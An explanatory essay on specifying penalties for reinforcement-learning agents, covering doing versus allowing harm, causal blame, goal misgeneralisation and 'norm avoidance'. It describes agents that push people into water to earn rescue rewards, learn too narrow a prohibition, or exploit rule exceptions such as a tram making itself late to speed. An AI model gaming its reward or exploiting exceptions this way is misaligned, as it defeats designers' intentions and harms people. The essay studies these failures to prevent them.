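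Keeping still can cause harm. Jonathan Bennett, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest. She will suffocate if he keeps still, but any movement would let her breathe. Most readers would say that he kills her by keeping still. A penalty that applies only to movement would not cover such cases.

The designer could exempt moves that take the robot off the bridge. The exemption would need a further condition for when somebody is behind the robot, and perhaps another for when the quickest way off is past the person in front.

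How the robot came to be in the way may also matter. The encyclopedia describes a woman who poisoned a teapot in the morning and could still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. According to Jason Hanna, she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so failing to warn him would be worse than allowing harm. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, so failing to warn him would also be less bad than doing harm. If that is right, a robot that walked onto the bridge and now blocks it has a stronger duty to clear the way than a robot that happens to be passing. A penalty based on current positions can't reflect this, because the positions are the same however the robot got there. The designer would have to add the relevant history to the state.

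Even a perfect description of the risky situations wouldn't settle how much risk is too much. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that nearly everything we do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should be as passive as possible, a conclusion few people accept. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the behaviour raises someone's risk, judged in advance. Her condition would permit crossing the bridge when it's empty but might count against walking right behind someone. It doesn't determine how large the penalty for added risk should be, and a penalty set too high can teach an agent to do nothing.

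### Penalising or rewarding the outcome

A penalty on the outcome applies however the harm came about. If the robot loses reward whenever a person drowns, it loses that reward whether it shoved them, frightened them or knocked them in with a crate. This covers many cases that a penalty on acts misses.

But a penalty only for drownings may come too late to prevent a push. In Dargasz's main layout, a person drowns after 15 steps in the water, so a robot penalised only for drownings can push someone in and pull them out within that time without penalty. Suppose this takes three steps longer than pushing the person in and leaving them there. The return is then 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314, which is more than the 0.229 for waiting. If the person is coming towards the robot, so that following them isn't an option, pushing them in and pulling them out is the best policy at any penalty weight.

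Penalising the robot as soon as anyone is in the water avoids this, but it also penalises the robot for people who fall in by themselves. If the robot can't affect those falls, the added penalty is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best. But if an episode ends on delivery, the robot can avoid the penalty by hurrying to finish before the person falls. And if the robot can prevent falls, it has a reason to patrol the bank, which is more than "do not push people" requires.

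Designers who do want the robot to help may add a reward for rescues. Dargasz rewards her agent only when the last person leaves the water, because a reward for each rescue, which seems equally sensible, would likely lead the agent to push people in so that it could rescue them.

Let b be the reward for a rescue, w the penalty for a push and k the number of steps between them. Leaving the delivery aside, pushing someone in and then rescuing them is worth

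γᵏb − w

at the moment of the push. If b and w are equal, the robot always loses by it. If a rescue earns twice what a push costs and γ is 0.9, the robot gains whenever it can complete the rescue within six steps. With no penalty for pushing, it gains every time. That last case is the relevant one here, because Dargasz trains the part of her agent that carries out rescues on the rescue reward alone.

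Her version removes the reward for having several people to rescue, but the agent still has a reason to push when nobody is in the water, because pushing someone in and pulling them out earns the reward. Two other features of her design limit this problem. Training episodes for this part of the agent end once everyone is out of the water, so it can't collect the reward repeatedly, and the finished agent uses this part only when somebody is already in the water.

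Another gap in the formula she prints is that, taken literally, it rewards the agent when the last person in the water drowns. It gives the reward whenever someone was in the water before a move and nobody is there afterwards, and a person who drowns leaves the map. Her program evidently doesn't work this way, since she reports low rescue totals in tests where people drowned quickly, but a programmer who copied the formula would reward the agent for a drowning it was meant to prevent.

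Moral philosophers generally don't let benefits cancel harms as freely as adding up rewards does. One possible objection to Mogensen and MacAskill is that our actions are as likely to do unforeseen good as unforeseen harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that the two reject this because they think doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. A designer who agrees with them would have to score rescues and pushes separately, or make the penalty for a push larger than the reward for any rescue.

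### Penalising the cause

The remaining option is to penalise the agent only for harm it causes. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, develops a method for this around the example of a camper called Albert. Albert can light his campfire at a safe spot, which is worth 10, or at an unsafe spot that is easier to reach, which is worth 20. A fire at the unsafe spot will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. But a pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

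The total is −100 if Albert doesn't camp, −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he camps unsafely. Because the forest burns in every case, the penalty for the fire doesn't affect his choice, and an agent that maximises reward learns to start the fire itself.

We might judge responsibility by asking whether the fire would have happened without Albert. It would have, so by this test he isn't responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Frances Howard-Snyder in which the test fails in the same way. Franz tortures a prisoner to death, but if he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner. Likewise, a robot that pushes someone off a bridge has pushed them, even if a second robot was about to do so.

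Herlau turns to a theory of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause events of that kind. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. Here A is Albert's choice (0 for no camping, 1 for safe, 2 for unsafe), P is 1 if the pyromaniac strikes, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The equation for F makes it 1 if A = 2 or P = 1. Unsafe camping counts as an actual cause of the fire if it meets these conditions:

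- Albert did camp unsafely, and the forest did burn.
- We can fix some of the other variables, possibly at values they didn't really have, so that changing Albert's choice would have prevented the fire.
- With those variables still fixed, putting Albert's choice back to "unsafe" brings the fire back, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

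The second condition matters most here. If we fix P at 0, the forest burns when Albert camps unsafely and survives when he camps safely. His choice is therefore a cause of the fire even though the pyromaniac would have burned the forest anyway. By the same reasoning, the pyromaniac's act is also a cause, but Albert should not be penalised for it.

Herlau therefore adds a measure of blame. For each cause, the agent estimates how many steps it will take for that cause to occur after the action it has chosen, and compares this with the longest delay it could have achieved:

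blame = 1 − (expected steps after the chosen action) / (longest expected delay)

If the chosen action brings about the event in one step and another action would have delayed it to ten steps from now, the blame is 0.9. When the forest burns, the agent loses 100 times the highest blame among the actual causes.

He uses time instead of probability because an episode ends when the forest burns. An agent that burns it immediately never sees the pyromaniac strike, so it could seem to have prevented the arson. The method also records the longest delay that was available earlier, so careful behaviour after a disastrous action doesn't reduce the blame. But if the agent does get back to safety, its earlier recklessness no longer counts against it.

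Herlau gave the pyromaniac a 10 percent chance of striking at each step, trained 50 agents with each method and tested each agent for 100 episodes. When actions always took effect, agents trained by ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action, averaged −80.000, while agents that learned from blame averaged −90.008. The lower figure is the better result because it means those agents camped safely. When actions took effect only some of the time, the averages were −82.286 and −90.640, since the pyromaniac sometimes struck before the agent had camped.

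The agents also assigned blame largely as intended. With reliable actions, they assigned blame of 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. With unreliable actions, they assigned 0.741 and 0.016.

With reliable actions, the blame-based reward is about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 for unsafe camping and 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 for safe camping. Blame is still a weighted penalty, so the agent can gain by accepting a small amount of it. Before the penalty, the unsafe spot is worth 10 more than the safe one, so the agent would choose it if the blame were below about 0.1, for instance because its campfire would make the blaze start only slightly earlier.

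The blame formula also stops distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it once the agent is able to help. Suppose Albert could telephone a ranger to delay the pyromaniac from step 10 to step 100. If he camps safely and doesn't call, his blame for the arson is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9, and he loses 90 for a fire that somebody else started. Herlau's experiment included no such action. Some people would welcome this result, and Bennett insists that "I could have prevented it" is very different from "I had nothing to do with it". But in the bridge example, a designer who wanted the robot only to avoid causing falls would get one that is also penalised for failing to prevent them.

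Herlau calls this view of blame rudimentary, and he leaves out intention. His method also requires the designer to supply a causal model and specify how the agent's situation determines its variables. The agent learns which of these variables it can influence, but it doesn't discover new ones. In the case of the person who takes fright and falls in, the model would have to include the robot's distance from people and how that distance affects where they step. A designer who hadn't thought of this would leave it out, just as they would leave crowding out of a penalty for pushing, and the method wouldn't count the robot as a cause of the fall. Even a complete model doesn't help when the robot crowds someone who stays on their feet, because there is no harm to trace to a cause.

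## How the training situations narrow the rule further

Even when a designer penalises exactly the right behaviour, the agent may learn to avoid it only in some situations. The agent learns from the penalty only in the situations it meets during training, and any feature they share can become part of the rule it learns.

### The swapped-bridge test

Dargasz, for example, trained an agent with a motionless person on one of two bridges, and it learned to cross by the other. She then moved the person to that other bridge and ran the agent again without retraining it. The agent delivered its parcel in all 1,000 episodes and pushed the person into the river in 438. It seems to have started on either bank at random. If so, about half the episodes needed no crossing, and the agent pushed the person into the river in nearly nine out of ten of the rest.

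The filter, a neural network whose input includes everyone's position on the map, should have blocked those moves. But in every training episode the person stood on the same tile. "Don't step onto a tile where someone is standing" and "don't step onto this tile" therefore ruled out the same moves, and the network could predict every push without using the person's position. Dargasz randomised where the agent started, but that couldn't distinguish the two rules.

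The filter may not have learned a rule about one tile. If it had, it would also have kept blocking the old bridge, which was now empty. But the policy that chooses the agent's route had learned to avoid that bridge, so the test gives little evidence either way.

Retraining only the filter reduced the pushes to zero, but the agent then delivered in only 586 episodes. Its route policy still led it to the bridge it had always used, where the new filter stopped it, and it wandered off into the water. Once Dargasz also retrained the route policy under the new filter, the agent delivered 1,000 times and pushed nobody. However, she had again trained it with the person in one fixed place, so if the person moved back to the first bridge, the agent would probably make the original mistake in reverse.

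Components other than the filter can fail in the same way. Dargasz's comparison agent, which has no filter and only weighted rewards, delivered in only 477 episodes after the swap and pushed the person in 195 episodes. A larger weight in the original training could not have prevented this, because nobody ever stood on the other bridge, so no penalty arose there. The main agent's rescue component had a similar problem. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in, the agent kept heading for the old spot and earned only 99 rescue rewards, although someone fell in during 396 episodes.

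Dargasz argues that explicit reasoning about duties protects her main agent from overfitting to one environment when it decides which duty comes first. That may be true, but the agent failed on the swapped bridges because it relied on a network that had learned too narrow a version of "push". The agent had been taught not to push people, but it detected no conflict in any episode, so it never had to decide which duty came first.

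### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) had already described this kind of failure for goals, defining it as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that works well in training but badly in new situations.

The best-known experiment, from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising moves, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

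"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

Different parts of the same agent had even learned different substitutes for the coin. One part, a network, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest beside the end wall and did not discernibly differ between scenes with and without a coin, which would have suggested a rule about walls. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so its behaviour followed a rule about direction.

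An agent can also learn a rule about appearances. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines, and the agent couldn't have learned that from training, where the target was always both yellow and a line. Similarly, if everyone a robot meets in training wears a yellow jacket, it may learn not to push yellow jackets rather than not to push people.

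The definition fits the swapped-bridge agent reasonably well, even though CoinRun involves something to seek and the filter on the bridge learned something to avoid. The fit holds because the agent behaved as though it earned 1 for a delivery and lost 1 only for pushing someone off one particular tile.

### Which rule the agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide reward more often. That leaves open which of several simple features an agent will use. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then trained some of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects at a time, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which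 one it reached first.

They gave each object a score s for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the others. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required them to be.

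Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so a designer can't count on agents generally preferring one or the other. Brown and Young developed a method for predicting these preferences from an agent's training history. It reduces the agent to a few numbers that determine its choices and simulates how training would change them. They report that it predicts well even for types of training history they had not used to fit it, but so far they have applied it only to these mazes.

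Their results on retraining matter more for repairing a prohibition. Preferences learned in the first round of training persisted through the second, even for features that the new goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. If the same holds for things to avoid, further training with people in yellow jackets, now of different heights and builds, might mostly strengthen the rule about jackets. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only objects that agents seek. Training a new network would avoid the problem but lose whatever the old one had learned correctly.

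### Telling the two gaps apart

A robot that pushes someone may have been trained with a badly written penalty, or it may have learned too little from a good one. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues explain that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way that scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training reward.

For a prohibition, this suggests running the penalty function on the episode where the agent did something wrong. If the function gives a penalty, the reward covered the case and the agent learned too narrow a rule. If not, the reward itself was too narrow.

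Dargasz's agent has both problems. She counted the 438 pushes with the same function that supplied the penalty in training, so the penalty applied to every push and the fault was in the learning. When the agent steps onto an occupied bridge without pushing anyone, her judge flags a violation but no penalty applies, so the fault is in the reward. More varied training would help with the pushes, but it wouldn't keep the agent off occupied bridges, because stepping onto one would still carry no penalty.

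When the penalty does fire, it also helps to check whether the agent could have earned more, under the reward it trained on, by leaving the person alone. On the two-row strip it couldn't. A robot that shoves people there because the penalty is only 0.1 has learned the reward correctly, and the mistake is that the penalty is too small. On the swapped bridges, the agent could have earned more by delivering across the empty bridge, where it would have avoided the penalty.

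An agent will also incur the penalty if it is lost or clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability. To separate it from goal misgeneralisation, they calculated the probability that a given path through a small grid came from an agent heading for some goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but success at the task is a rough substitute. The swapped-bridge agent delivered every time, so it was hardly lost. The comparison agent failed to deliver in more than half its episodes and may well have been lost.

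Both gaps can be present at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes for AI systems in general. Suppose the penalty depends on a bumper sensor, and during training the person always stands on the same bridge. On the other bridge, the robot shoves someone with a crate. This doesn't trigger the penalty, so the designer extends it to cover crates and retrains the robot in the old layout. The robot may still push people on the other bridge, with or without a crate. The designer therefore has to repeat the test after each repair.

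It also requires that someone can calculate the penalty. This is easy in a simulation, because the program records who ended up in the water. A robot at work often receives no reward at all, and its owner could calculate the penalty afterwards only if they had recorded enough of what happened.

### How far varied training helps

The obvious remedy for narrow learning is to move the person around in training, and Dargasz's simulations provide some evidence for this. In her layout with a single bridge and one person walking across it, the person appeared on different tiles during training, and the filter learned to block exactly the moves that lead onto an occupied tile. On a larger map with people crossing all three bridges, the agent pushed people 40 times and detected 40 conflicts between not pushing and rescuing. But Dargasz tested these agents in the same layouts they had trained in, so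 the results don't show how they would behave in a new one. The larger map also took more training, with 100,000 single-move episodes for the filter compared with 30,000 for the single bridge.

Varied training situations help only if some of them distinguish the intended rule from the substitute. CoinRun levels varied in almost every respect, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, they placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner. Enlarging the region helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. A few cases that clearly contradict the substitute may help more than many that nearly fit it, although these results come from different games.

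Agents don't always learn the true goal when 2 percent of training levels separate it from a substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of their three maze games kept pursuing the substitute until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough.

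They also prove that training may not rule out the substitute goal if the levels that separate it from the intended goal are rare. Let α be the share of levels that separate the two goals, and rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can end at any policy within a small distance ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may end at this agent's policy.

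The same reasoning qualifies what we said about penalty weights, since a heavier penalty can help an agent learn from rare cases. Suppose the person stands on the other bridge in a fraction α of training episodes, and the agent pushes them each time. Ignoring discounting, the penalty lowers the agent's reward by an average of αw per episode. With w = 1 and α = 0.01, the reduction is 0.01, which is easy to miss when a delivery is worth up to 1. Increasing w makes the reduction more noticeable, but if the case never occurs, the reduction is zero at any weight.

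Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets there:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and has the agent train on them more often. An agent that avoids pushing people on one bridge but not the other would have high regret whenever someone stood on the second bridge, so the adversary would select that situation until the agent learned not to push people there either. In theory, a policy that keeps its worst regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralise badly on any level the adversary can choose.

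The method helped, but not always. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based version generalised correctly when 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was of this kind, but it needed the exact highest possible return for each level, which is rarely available. With an estimate based on the highest return achieved so far, the same version did worse than random sampling in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. The agent rarely achieved high returns by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were too low to identify those levels.

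If no training level separates the two rules, an adversary that only replays existing levels can't find a case that does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this by letting the adversary edit levels in ways that could create such cases. On the bridges, that would mean letting it move the person. Such edits are easy to allow once somebody has thought of them, but a designer who hasn't considered that people might stand elsewhere or wear different clothes may not allow them.

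The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare cases it selects, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. In the example of the crate on the two-row strip, if the penalty is based on the bumper, a robot that has learned to keep clear of people with or without a crate has a regret of 0.139, because it could earn that much more by shoving them aside with the crate. The adversary would keep supplying levels with crates until the robot learned to push people with them, so the designer would need to correct the penalty before training this way.

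## How an agent can exploit the exceptions to a rule

Many rules have exceptions. A self-driving car should stay off the pavement, for example, but it may have to drive onto the pavement to let a fire engine past. To build such an exception into the reward, a designer switches off the penalty in certain situations. If the agent gains from the forbidden act, it then also gains from getting into those situations.

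### Pac-Man and the orange ghost

In *Pac-Man*, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A special pellet scares the ghosts, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each, as much as twenty ordinary pellets. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) forbade an agent to eat ghosts, as a stand-in for an ethical rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a version of this rule with one exception, which lets an agent next to an orange ghost eat it in self-defence. The exception was meant as a last resort, but it lets the agent gain points by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them.

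In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this *norm avoidance*. The agent follows a norm's formal rules but gets around its purpose.

Alcaraz attributes the orange-ghost rule to Neufeld and colleagues, but it isn't among the eight rule sets they tested. The closest is a rule that lets the agent eat any ghost once it has eaten one. A supervising program blocked every move that might count as eating a ghost, unless every available move might, which can happen when scared ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor. In 1,000 games, the agent broke this rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. With a narrower exception, which allowed it to eat only more ghosts of the same colour, it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. With no exception, it ate about 43.

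Neufeld and colleagues think the points from ghosts the agent was permitted to eat influenced its learning and drew it into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating one. That may be right, but a rise from about 43 violations to 55 or 57 could easily be chance. They suggest withholding the reward for anything that results from a violation. This wouldn't help with the orange ghosts, because walking up to a ghost breaks no rule.

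### Fences and dogs

Researchers in deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligations, prohibitions and permissions, worked on related problems in the 1990s. *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (Prakken and Sergot, 1996) considers a regulation for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. The second part is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which takes effect when someone breaks another obligation. An owner who puts up a white fence obeys the second part but still breaks the first.

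Suppose the regulation also allowed a fence for anyone who keeps a dog. An owner who wants a fence could then get a dog and put up the fence without breaking any rule. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat contrary-to-duty obligations as a special kind of exception, but the two are very different for an agent trained on penalties, because only an ordinary exception, like the one for dog owners, removes the penalty.

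In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan write the exception into the obligation, so that something should be the case under a given condition unless something else is the case. The exception applies whenever the "unless" condition holds, even if the agent caused it to hold. Alcaraz says that later researchers in deontic logic took up this problem by asking which states an agent can control.

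His own example is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which he says happened partly because people wanted to get round the restrictions on going outside. He sees nothing wrong with people walking a dog they already had or would have adopted anyway. But we can't tell these owners from the others by watching them walk their dogs.

### Compliance, defeat and violation

Suppose a tram may not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. Alcaraz says the tram *complies* if it keeps to the limit, even if it is late. Being late *defeats* the norm, meaning that an exception applies. A *violation* is a failure to comply with an undefeated norm.

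For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the function C is 0 if the agent complies with norm n and −1 if it doesn't. The function D is −1 if something has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. Violations are then given by

V = min(0, C − D)

| The tram is | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time and within the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on time and speeding | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| late and speeding | −1 | −1 | 0 |
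| late and within the limit | 0 | −1 | 0 |

AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an existing training method that handles exceptions by penalizing violations. Such a penalty applies only in the second row. If the tram can make itself late, it moves from the second row to the third and avoids the penalty, however large it is.

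Not everyone who uses an exception is abusing it, so Alcaraz allows two excuses:

- E₁: an external cause defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to the agent's goal.
- E₂: the agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

A step is norm avoidance if

C = −1 and D = −1 and neither E₁ nor E₂ holds.

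The dissertation says that a step is avoidant if at least one of the two conditions fails. Taken literally, this would make driving on the pavement avoidant even when the road is blocked and there is no other route, since only E₁ holds in that case. Alcaraz marks this behaviour as correct, so he presumably means that both conditions must fail.

He also cites *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) as an earlier example, because its agent violated norms in deadlocks it could have avoided. These cases don't strictly meet the definition, which requires that something has defeated the norm.

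### Deciding who is responsible

To use these distinctions in training, the agent has to estimate where its actions will lead. It learns a separate value function for each quantity: Q_R for reward, Q_V for violations, Q_C for compliance, Q_D for defeat and Q_G for reaching goals. In a world without chance events, Q_D(s, a, n) is 0 if the agent can still keep norm n in force after taking action a in state s, and −1 if something will defeat the norm whatever the agent does next.

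The agent is *responsible* for the defeat of a norm if it takes action a when there is another available action x such that

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

Another action would have made the defeat less likely. The program records this so that it can treat the agent as responsible when the agent later exploits the exception.

Q_D can't simply add up its signals as Q_R does. A road that is blocked stays blocked, so D is −1 at every step. A three-step route would score −3 and a five-step route −5, and the test would hold a car responsible for the blockage if it took the longer route. Alcaraz therefore uses the worst value along the path:

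Q_D(s, a, n) ← Q_D(s, a, n) + α[min(D(s, a, s′, n), max Q_D(s′, a′, n)) − Q_D(s, a, n)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Both routes now score −1, so the car isn't responsible. He uses the same update for violations, so a path with ten violations scores no worse than a path with one. He also offers a version that adds up violations, for designers who want fewer or shorter ones.

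The test doesn't work if the exception would have arisen anyway. The rule that Dargasz's judge applies to the bridge amounts to "do not step onto the bridge unless it is empty". If the person on the bridge will soon walk off, Q_D is −1 for every action, including frightening them off now. The robot could frighten them off and cross the empty bridge without being responsible for the exception under this test. Herlau's method, which is based on actual causation, could detect this because its measure of blame depends on how much sooner an event happens.

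When outcomes depend on chance, the test can also be too strict. If a tram driver helps a passenger and this raises the chance of running late from 30 to 31 percent, the tram counts as responsible for any delay.

Alcaraz points out that several agents could defeat one another's norms. If two trams delay each other, neither is responsible for its own lateness, so both are allowed to speed.

### Ranking the criteria

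Alcaraz has his agents compare actions *lexicographically* instead of converting these values into weighted penalties. The first criterion decides, and later ones matter only when there is a tie. A designer can therefore use something other than the task reward to break ties like the one between following and waiting on Dargasz's bridge.

He proposes three orderings, where ≻ means "takes priority over":

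- Lex: Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_R
- Lex-C: Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R
- Lex-O: Q_V ≻ Q_C‡ ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R

Q_C† counts non-compliance with a norm only if the agent is responsible for the norm's defeat. The agent learns Q_C† after Q_C and Q_D because it depends on both.

In Alcaraz's example, the tram can wait at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speed to make up the time. If it leaves on schedule, it arrives on time without speeding but carries fewer passengers. Suppose waiting and speeding is worth 12, leaving on time is worth 10, and never leaving is worth 0.

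| First choice | Q_V | Q_C† | Q_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then speed | 0 | −1 | 12 |
| Leave on time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the choices involves a violation, so an agent that chose by reward right after checking for violations would wait and then speed. Lex rules that out at the second criterion because the tram made itself late. It then picks leaving on time because that earns more than never leaving.

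If a power cut has already made the tram late, every action has the same Q_D, so the tram isn't responsible and Lex lets it speed. A penalty for all speeding would also stop the tram from waiting on purpose, but it would remove this exception.

Lex allows an agent to use an exception that somebody else created, even when the agent could easily comply. Under Lex, a car that finds the road blocked will drive on the pavement if that is quicker than a detour. Lex-C adds two criteria to prevent this. It first selects the actions that reach as many goals as possible, then chooses the most compliant of those. Goals have to come first because otherwise the car would stay where it was whenever the pavement was the only way through.

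Lex-O makes an allowance for agents that had a good reason to create an exception. Q_C‡ is the same as Q_C†, except that it ignores non-compliance if the agent earlier took an action that meets these conditions:

- The action was the best available for reaching one of the agent's goals.
- It also kept expected violations to a minimum.
- It didn't commit the agent to exploiting an exception of its own making.

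Waiting at the stop fails the last condition, since in Alcaraz's model the late tram can reach its destination only by speeding.

### Six small tests

Alcaraz sorts situations by whether the agent itself defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal it can reach only by defeating the norm. He discards two of the eight combinations because an agent can't defeat a norm that an external cause has already defeated. He represents the other six as tiny environments with no chance events. The table shows whether each method produces the behaviour he considers correct.

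| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The road is blocked and there is no other route | Use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The road is blocked but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. A household may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
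| 4. The same, but the household can give energy to its neighbours | Give energy away, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. The tram can wait for passengers and then speed | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The same, but serving a busy stop is a second goal | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Maximising reward alone gives the correct behaviour in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Where a method rates two paths as equally good, Alcaraz reports the worse one, so the scores for his orderings aren't the result of lucky tie-breaking.

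The reward-only agent is of limited use as a comparison because it exploits an exception only in cases 2 and 5. In cases 3, 4 and 6 it violates the norm, since nothing in its reward discourages violations. A better comparison would be an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward. Going by Alcaraz's descriptions, this agent would be correct in cases 1 and 4 and would exploit an exception in the other four. Compared with this agent, the test of responsibility in Lex corrects cases 3, 5 and 6 but gets case 4 wrong.

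In case 4, the household gives some of its energy to its neighbours. That leaves it with less than the optimal amount, so it may now buy from the national grid. Under Lex and Lex-C, it gives the energy away but doesn't buy more, because it is responsible for the shortfall. Lex-O lets it do both. Alcaraz thinks Lex-O is right, but adds in a footnote that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then be correct in all six cases, while Lex-O would be correct in five.

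One argument for his view is that Lex-O ranks goals above reward, so the household would give energy away even if it couldn't buy any afterwards. But if the restriction exists to limit demand on the national grid, a purchase after a gift strains the grid as much as any other purchase.

The allowance in Lex-O may also be too broad. The formula doesn't tie it to a particular norm, so giving energy away could later excuse the household for exploiting an exception to an unrelated norm. The six cases can't test this, because each has only one norm.

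### What the designer has to supply

Lex-C and Lex-O require the designer to label the steps that reach a goal, and a goal that the agent can achieve three times needs three labels. Alcaraz suggests that methods for discovering subgoals automatically could eventually replace this manual labelling. Lex's main advantage is that it needs no goal labels, but all three orderings need the functions C and D, so somebody still has to define compliance and every exception.

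Whether an action counts as avoidance can depend on what is labelled a goal. In cases 5 and 6, the tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers. In case 5, the passengers only add to its reward, so it should have left on time. In case 6, serving them is a listed goal, so the tram is right to wait, although it should then make up the time without speeding. An operator who wanted longer waits could justify them just by listing service to the extra passengers as a goal.

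A strict ranking can cause trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Even a tiny difference in the risk of a violation outweighs any difference in lower-ranked criteria, so the agent may take a long detour to avoid a negligible risk. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance at each stage. Neufeld et al. (2026) warn that an agent may ignore everything except its highest-priority norm, and report better overall performance in Pac-Man with a weaker form of ranking.

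### Reward hacking and safety constraints

Alcaraz considers norm avoidance and reward hacking distinct, though they can occur together. In his view, an agent that hacks its reward fails at its task, whereas an agent that avoids a norm accomplishes the task in a way the designer didn't expect.

This distinction works only if the task is all the designer cares about. If the designer also cares how the agent does the task, an agent that makes itself late in order to speed is gaming the specification. The encoded and intended rewards are also hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, whose work Alcaraz cites, if the designer would subtract more for deliberate lateness than the 2 points the tram gains from it.

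The tram can exploit the exception because the designer wrote "unless the tram is late" but meant "unless the tram is late through no fault of its own". In case 2, the designer wrote "unless the road is blocked" but meant "unless there is no other way through". A designer could correct each exception by hand. Alcaraz's orderings in effect add such qualifications to all the exceptions at once.

Norm avoidance is still a useful category because designers can check whether the agent can bring about each exception they wrote, while they have no list of the ways a robot could hurt someone without pushing them.

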